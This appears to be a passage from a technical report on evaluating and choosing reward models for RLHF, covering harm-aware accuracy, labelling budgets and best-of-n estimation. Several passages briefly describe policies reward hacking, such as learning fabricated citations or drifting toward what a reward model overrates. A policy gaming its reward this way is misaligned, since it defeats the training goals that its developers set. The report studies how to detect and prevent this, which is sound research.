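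Some reward model mistakes are therefore harmless. If a bad response should score −0.8 but gets −0.3, training still lowers its probability when the policy's average score is 0.2. In this idealised setting the average can only rise, so a response that starts below it stays below it. However, scoring the best possible response too low can do harm, because it can prevent the policy from learning that response.

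Mistakes on responses that the policy almost never writes are also benign, but only for a limited time. The theorem guarantees this only if the starting probability of the misjudged responses is exponentially smaller for longer runs. This is consistent with the earlier example of fabricated citations, where strong optimisation makes a rare flaw common.

A familiar harmful mistake is for the reward model to give a bad response the highest score, so that the policy learns to write it. A bad response that scores below the best one can also slow learning if it scores above average and the policy writes it often.

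The paper finds, surprisingly, that a reward model's mistake can help training. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is 0, so the excellent response's logit rises at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ and the mediocre one's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. The policy shifts towards the mediocre response because it writes that response more often. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The excellent response's logit then rises at a rate of 0.095, and the logits of all other responses fall.

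The paper proves that the delay caused by a mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough. Here, the rewards with the higher starting variance are the worse choice. Variance starts at 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the mistaken ones, but the mistaken ones lead more directly to the excellent response. With the true rewards, variance falls to 0.0004 once the policy writes the mediocre response 99% of the time and the excellent one 1% of the time.

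These proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy. The main theorem also assumes that raising one response's logit has no direct effect on the logits of the others. If the mediocre and excellent responses are very similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy reach the excellent one, so a mistake that is beneficial under the theorem's assumptions can do harm.

The same kind of attraction appeared when the researchers trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving half the reward for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both taught the policy both constraints in about half of the runs. In the others it learned neither, probably because it rarely wrote a response that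 earned any reward.

### An accuracy score that forgives

Harm-aware accuracy applies this theory to a labelled test set. An item has a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more worse responses $y_k^-$. Ordinary accuracy counts the item as correct if $y^+$ gets the highest score. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every worse response scores below the policy's average, so the condition becomes

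$$\max_k\, r(x,y_k^-) \;<\; \max\big\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\,\big\}.$$

The researchers estimated $\bar r(x)$ from ten responses sampled from the starting policy.

Suppose the reward model gives the policy's responses to a prompt an average score of 1.0. If it scores the better test response 0.4 and the worse one 0.7, it has misranked them, but the measure does not count the mistake because training would make both less likely. If it scores them 1.1 and 1.3, the measure counts the mistake because training would favour the worse response.

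The measure requires no new labels, but how many mistakes it counts depends on how good the policy is compared with the test responses. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, harm-aware and ordinary accuracy were identical for 10 of the 13 reward models tested. This base model had not been tuned to answer prompts, so the test responses probably scored above its average nearly every time. If a policy were much stronger than the test responses, nearly every mistake would fall below its average and not be counted, so every reward model would score close to 100%. A laboratory with a strong policy would therefore still need test responses of similar quality.

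### Thirteen reward models and four policies

The researchers tested the measure on their RLOO runs with 13 public reward models and four policies. The test items were UltraFeedback response pairs for the policy's training prompts, with labels from ArmoRM.

The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the rise in gold reward, calculated from the paper's listed results and rounded to one decimal place. The weighted versions give more weight to test responses that the policy is more likely to write.

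| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Weighted harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted training clearly better than accuracy did for the two Llama policies, but almost no better for OLMo and no better for Qwen. The highest correlation the paper reports is just under 0.4. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so none of these results shows that a measure predicts better than chance for a given policy. The paper reports similar trends with another set of prompts, with another gold reward model and with a GPT model as the judge.

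Comparing the measures by the improvement lost when each is used to choose a reward model gives a similar result. Choosing by ordinary accuracy leads to OffsetBias for all four policies. This gives up 26% of the best available improvement for the larger Llama policy, 18% for the smaller one, 16% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy leads to GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for both Llama policies and OLMo. That model is the best choice for the Llama policies, but it gives up 22% for OLMo, more than OffsetBias does.

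Neither ordinary nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the worst failure. Training with InternLM2-1.8B lowered Qwen's gold reward by 0.969, while each of the other 12 reward models raised it by at least 2. InternLM2-1.8B also did poorly with the smaller Llama policy, where the GPT judge preferred the trained policy to its starting version in only 0.9% of comparisons. Yet on the test items for these two policies, InternLM2-1.8B ranked in the middle of the 13 reward models by both measures, so a team that avoided only the lowest scorers could easily have chosen it.

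Weighting by probability raised the correlations for OLMo, slightly lowered them for Qwen, and had a small or mixed effect for the Llama policies. This counts against the simplest mismatch explanation, that accuracy predicts training poorly mainly because it includes responses the policy is unlikely to produce, although the weights were mild. The test used the policy's own samples only to estimate the average score, not to measure accuracy.

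The paper suggests that there may be a limit to how well any measure based only on rankings can predict training, because rankings don't show how much better one response is than another. Two reward models can make the same ranking mistakes but differ greatly in how strongly they push the policy. Combining harm-aware accuracy with reward variance might address this, but the paper did not test that combination.

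### Predicting the trained policy itself

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, try to predict the policy that training would produce. Their method uses policies that a team has already trained with other rewards. By the formula for the ideal trained policy, its log-probabilities equal those of the starting policy plus $r/\beta$ and a constant. So if a new reward equals $0.7\,r_1 + 0.3\,r_2$, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the ideal policies for $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same starting policy and $\beta$, then

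$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) = 0.7\,\log \pi_1(y|x) + 0.3\,\log \pi_2(y|x) + \text{constant}.$$

The weights can be estimated from samples without further reinforcement learning, so a team could inspect the predicted responses for signs of reward hacking before starting a run. The prediction is exact only if the new reward is such a combination and the earlier policies are ideal. The formula also describes the end of training, so it doesn't show how quickly a real run would get there, and reward variance affects that speed.

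### Why best-of-n is different

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so reward variance does not affect which response it selects. It would always select the same response with the wide and narrow reward models in the first example, even though one has 900 times the variance of the other.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n because it selects the best of the $n$ samples, so scoring mistakes can't help. During training, scoring a mediocre response too low can help because it stops the policy from moving towards that response, but best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged.

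This difference fits the results of Malik and colleagues, whose benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results much better than PPO results. But it can't explain every gap between best-of-n and PPO results. Fang and colleagues found that reward models with similar best-of-n results behaved differently under PPO, and the weaker ones failed through reward hacking, not the slow learning that low variance would cause.

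The proof covers only perfectly accurate reward models. A team using best-of-n can ignore reward variance, but it still needs to know how the reward model ranks the policy's best responses.

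## How can a team test a reward model on its own policy's responses?

A team can sample its policy's responses to the policy's training prompts, collect labels for them, and score the same responses with every candidate reward model. A few hundred labels may be enough to compare two candidates. No published experiment has followed the whole procedure and then trained policies to see whether it picked the right reward model. Experiments support some of the steps, and the others rest on argument.

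| Step | How it can fail | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Take prompts from the training set | The policy gets nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong | Experiments with public reward models |
| Sample from the starting policy | Training changes the responses | Mixed: strong in the Pythia experiment, weak with flipped labels |
| Add responses from a trial run | The trial ends before the policy finds the reward model's weaknesses | Argument |
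| Add the highest-scoring of many samples | Each candidate picks different responses, so each needs its own labels | Theory and best-of-n experiments |
| Label the responses | The labeller makes the same mistakes as a candidate | Experiments with several gold reward models |
| Score all candidates on the same items | There are too few labels to separate them | Standard statistics |
| Repeat during training | Labels arrive too late to help | Argument |

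### Choosing the prompts and responses

The team can draw prompts at random from the training set, which keeps the mix of subjects the same as in training. It should generate new responses, because the reward model may already have been trained on labelled responses to those prompts. The team can drop prompts on which the policy's responses are all correct or all incorrect, but it should record how many it dropped, because this makes the remaining set harder or easier than the training set.

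*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a small version of this sampling. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B, the policy they were about to train, write 16 responses to each prompt. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then labelled each response correct or incorrect. The researchers used the labelled responses to train reward models, but a team could use the same method to test them.

The team also needs responses from a partly trained policy, which it can collect in a short trial run. *WildReward* (2026) recommends checking reward models with online DPO, in which the current policy writes eight responses to each prompt and learns from the ones the reward model scores highest and lowest. Such a run also shows directly whether the policy improves. But the policy will drift towards whatever that reward model overrates, so a test built from only one candidate's trial would be unfair to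 that candidate. The team can avoid this by running a trial with each finalist and pooling the responses.

Saving responses takes much less storage than saving policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* saved responses every 10 training steps but the policy's weights only every 50. The team should save each response with its prompt, training step and reward, so that it can later work out how often the reward model was right at each stage.

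Random samples also contain few of the responses that a reward model would select. To test these, the team can sample 64 responses to each prompt and find the one that each of two candidate reward models scores highest. If both models score the same response highest, no label is needed. Otherwise, a labeller compares the two top responses, which shows directly which model is better for best-of-64. But a third candidate will have new top responses, which need new labels.

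### Who decides which response is better?

An answer key is the most reliable source of labels, but it covers few tasks, and comparing responses against it can still produce errors. When Malik and colleagues built the mathematics items for RewardBench 2, exact matching failed because answers differed in rounding, units and form. They then used a language model to compare the answers, but it also made mistakes, so they verified every item by hand.

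For most other tasks, either people or another model must judge the responses. People may be unable to judge a strong policy's work. An annotator who can't follow the proofs being compared may choose the one that reads more clearly, and reward models that do the same will then score higher on the test. Giving annotators more time, reference material or tools helps only up to a point. The team could restrict the test to responses that its annotators can check, but it would then learn nothing about how the reward model handles those that are hardest to check.

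A gold reward model can label any number of responses, but it may make the same errors as the candidate, especially if both were trained on the same data. The candidate's measured accuracy will then be too high. If people relabel a random sample of a hundred or so pairs, they should be able to detect the problem if it is large. If the labeller is a general language model, asking it to compare responses is better than asking it to score each one out of ten. Malik and colleagues found that models often gave the same score to several of the four responses in an item.

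### How many labels does a comparison need?

For a single reward model with accuracy $a$ on $N$ independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{500}} \approx 0.021.$$

With 500 pairs, a measured accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about four percentage points at 95% confidence. This is enough to identify a bad reward model but not to distinguish between two similar ones. If two reward models have true accuracies of 65% and 68%, and the team tests each on a separate set of pairs, it needs about 3,900 pairs per reward model, or 7,800 labels in total, for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

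Testing both on the same pairs needs far fewer labels. When two reward models order a pair the same way, both are right or both are wrong, so the pair can't show which is better. When they disagree, exactly one is right. Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which they disagree and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy. The number of pairs needed is then about

$$N \approx 7.85\,\frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2},$$

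and only the disagreements, $dN$ of them, need labels. The constant 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of success. For a three-point difference, this gives:

| Share of pairs in dispute | Pairs to score | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 90 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 350 |
| 28% | 2,400 | 680 |
| 45% (unrelated errors) | 3,900 | 1,700 |

The third row is the most realistic for public reward models. ArmoRM and GRM-Gemma-2-2B disagreed on 26% to 30% of the pairs from the six policies that Razin and colleagues tested. Two versions of one reward model will usually disagree less. A team that labels only the pairs on which the two candidates disagree can measure the difference in their accuracy, but not how accurate either one is. To find out whether either is good enough, the team also has to label some random pairs.

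Labeling mistakes quickly increase the number of labels needed. If one label in five is wrong at random, the three-point difference shrinks to 1.8 points, and the number of labels needed in the second row rises from 350 to about 970.

Taking many pairs from each prompt also gives less information than the number of pairs suggests, because a reward model that misjudges one response gets several pairs wrong. Five responses to each of 500 prompts make 5,000 pairs. If the errors on pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, those pairs are worth only about 1,800 independent ones. The team should therefore calculate margins of error by resampling whole prompts.

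Choosing the best of many candidates on a small test also tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* chose the best checkpoint of each reward model on 100 held-out samples. At 65% accuracy, the standard error on 100 samples is 4.8 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-scoring one would look about seven points better than it is. Testing only the winner on a second set of labeled samples would give an unbiased figure.

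### Labelling the largest disagreements

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, save more labels by choosing only the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. They first rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. With $s_A$ and $s_B$ as the rescaled scores, the disagreement on a pair of responses is

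$$D = \Big|\big[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)\big] - \big[s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|.$$

If reward model A scores the two responses 0.8 and 0.4 while B scores them 0.3 and 0.6, $D$ is 0.7.

The researchers applied this to ten public reward models and 1,000 prompts, with five responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they took the ten response pairs with the largest $D$ and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the wins and losses into a ranking.

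The method took 450 labels, and its rankings varied much less between repeated runs than rankings from 450 randomly chosen pairs. Labelling every possible pair would take 10,000 labels, which no team would do. With five pairs per pairing, or 225 labels in all, the method gave nearly the same ranking as with 100 per pairing.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest agreement with the judge, at 91.6% of its disputed pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, at 24.9%, although it leads RewardBench 2. These rates differ from ordinary accuracy. They average almost exactly 50% across the ten reward models because, when the judge agrees with one model in a dispute, it normally disagrees with another. A reward model can also order ordinary pairs well while disagreeing with the judge on most of its largest disputes.

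Luo and colleagues did not train any policies, so they could not check whether the ranking predicts training results. Other experiments give mixed evidence. The lowest-ranked reward model also did poorly in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, but the top-ranked one brought no improvement in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

A team could run the same competition on its own policy's responses, though nobody appears to have tested this. Keeping only pairs that the two reward models order differently would be wise. If A scores the first response 0.9 above the second and B scores it 0.1 above, $D$ is 0.8, but both models will match the label or both will miss it. The rescaling can also distort the choice of pairs. One extreme score squeezes all of a reward model's other scores together, so the other model's scores largely determine $D$. The chosen pairs will then be those on which the other model's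 scores differ most, which probably favors that model.

Choosing pairs by disagreement also misses mistakes that all the candidates share. If they all overrate fabricated citations, responses with fabricated citations won't come up for labelling. This is another reason to label some random pairs as well.

Luo and colleagues checked the judging by having three researchers label 200 of the disputed pairs. Three language models agreed with the majority vote on 92.5% to 94.5% of them. Agreement may be lower on a policy-matched test set, where the responses tend to be closer in quality. Two language models agreed far less often on RewardBench 2's factuality items.

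### Estimating the results of best-of-n

A team that uses best-of-n has to choose $n$ as well as a reward model. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, estimate the true quality at every $n$ from one labelled response per prompt. Their method relies on the fact that best-of-n favours a response only according to its rank. If a response outscores a share $F$ of the policy's responses, and no two responses tie, then best-of-n returns it

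$$w_n = n\,F^{\,n-1}$$

times as often as the policy writes it. At $n = 256$, a response that outscores 99% of the others has a weight of about 20, while the weight of a median response is practically zero. The team can estimate $F$ by sampling and scoring more responses, which needs no labels and no access to the policy's probabilities.

The estimator combines these weights with a rough prediction of each label:

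$$\hat V_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\hat v_n(x_i) + w_n(x_i,y_i)\,\big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts, $\ell_i$ is the true label of response $y_i$, $\hat\mu$ is the predicted label, and $\hat v_n$ is the average predicted label of the responses that best-of-n would pick. If a response has a predicted label of 0.9 and a weight of 7 but is actually wrong ($\ell_i = 0$), that prompt's contribution falls by 6.3. Averaged over many prompts, these corrections cancel the errors in the predictions. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust. Poor predictions make this one less precise but don't bias it.

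Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with three policies and two small reward models. The table shows how many percentage points best-of-256 gained or lost compared with taking a single response.

| Policy | OASST reward model (1.4B) | Skywork reward model (1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With the same prompts and $n$, the OASST reward model helps one policy and harms the other two. A team can detect this difference by testing the reward model on each policy's own responses, but not from a single benchmark score.

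For Qwen with the OASST reward model, the best choice is not to use best-of-n. Picking the $n$ with the highest estimated quality led to a harmful choice in 73% of 100 trials. A more cautious rule, which uses best-of-n only if the lower confidence limit on the improvement is above zero, cut harmful choices to 14%. However, the cautious rule reduces the gain somewhat in cases where selection works well. For Gemma with the Skywork reward model, the average gain fell from 22.9 points to 20.6.

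The method's estimates are imprecise at large $n$, because few randomly chosen responses rank high enough to count. At $n = 256$, the 3,973 labels were as informative as only about 25. The 95% interval for Qwen with the OASST reward model was over 22 points wide, too wide to detect a loss of 1.5 points. The cautious rule prevents harm mostly by keeping the team from acting on such weak evidence. The 95% intervals at this $n$ were still too narrow, since they contained the true value in only 75% to 90% of trials. Deliberately labelling more high-scoring responses should help, provided the team adjusts the weights to account for that selection.

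A team could use the same labels to evaluate best-of-n and to measure ordinary accuracy. Schweisthal and colleagues show mathematically that the weights also give an estimate of how often the best-of-n response would beat an ordinary one, provided both responses in each labelled pair are independent samples from the policy. They report no experiment on this version. The method also does not extend to policy gradient training, which can make responses common for reasons other than their rank.

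### Checking for sensitivity to style

Training often changes a policy's style, for example by making its responses longer or adding more formatting. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) test whether such changes weaken a reward model's judgement. They alter labelled pairs in ten ways. Five affect the prompt, such as typing errors, and five affect the responses, such as synonyms, translation or extra structure. For each pair, they record how much the reward model's confidence in the better response falls. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls.

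To test whether a fall could be due to chance, they randomly swap the "before" and "after" values within pairs many times and count how often the average fall is at least as large as the one observed. Comparing each pair with itself removes the variation between easy and hard pairs, so the test can detect smaller effects with the same number of pairs. A team can use the same test to compare two reward models.

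Of the 26 reward models that Zang and colleagues tested on chat responses, about four in five lost confidence significantly under at least one change. Synonyms and translation affected the models most, and the translation result is useful to a team whose policy will answer in several languages. The team can reuse its labelled pairs, as long as rewriting the responses doesn't change which one is better. It should check whether any rankings reverse as well as measuring the effect size, because a tiny but consistent fall in confidence gives a large effect size without changing any rankings.

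Zang and colleagues also used ten of the reward models for PPO, five with low risk scores and five with high ones. With each reward model, they trained one policy in normal conditions and another with altered prompts and responses, then had GPT-4o compare the two. The higher the reward model's risk score, the worse the policy trained with alterations did against the normal one, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This supports the risk score as a measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't show which reward model trains the best policy, because a reward model that produced two equally poor policies would do well on this comparison. Choosing reward models from the two extremes also tends to strengthen the correlation.

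### What the test costs

Computing time is a small part of the cost. Malik and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 8 minutes to score the more than 7,000 responses in RewardBench 2. At that speed, scoring 2,400 pairs takes five or six minutes. One of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, which is enough for more than 5,000 such evaluations on a single GPU.

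If a person needs five minutes for each judgement, 680 labels take about 57 hours, and long technical responses could take several times as long. But a team that eliminates three of five candidate reward models before training saves about 2,300 GPU-hours.

The test is better for shortlisting reward models than for choosing one, since models that score the starting policy's responses accurately can still fail in PPO, as Malik and colleagues' Llama-based ones did. The shortlisted models therefore still need trial runs. The team can also use the policy samples to measure reward variance and harm-aware accuracy with little extra work, since the same samples can be reused for every candidate.

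A team can repeat the test during training with fewer labels if it only wants to catch a large fall in accuracy. With 200 fresh pairs, the margin of error is between six and seven percentage points at 65% accuracy. The team could label a batch of this size whenever the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passes a set level. If it then retrains the reward model on those pairs, it needs new pairs for the next test.

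### Can private tests support a public leaderboard?

If every team used its own policy, prompts and labels, nobody could compare the results, and developers could publish only the favourable ones. Public benchmarks avoid these problems and remain useful for ruling out bad reward models.

A ranking of finished reward models is less useful if the models don't transfer between policies. A public leaderboard could instead rank the combinations of data and training methods used to build them, which Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy. Its organisers would apply each combination to the starting models of several open policies, test the resulting reward models on those policies' responses, and publish separate results for each policy.

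A well-funded organiser could afford to run such a leaderboard. Malik and colleagues used 64 GPU-hours per pass over the data to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model. At one pass each, applying ten recipes to five policies would take 3,200 GPU-hours, about as much as four of their PPO runs. A team could then look up the policy most like its own, choose a recipe that did well on it, and check that choice with a small private test. The leaderboard would have to leave out reward models whose developers keep the training data secret. It would be useful only if recipes transfer between policies better than finished reward models do.
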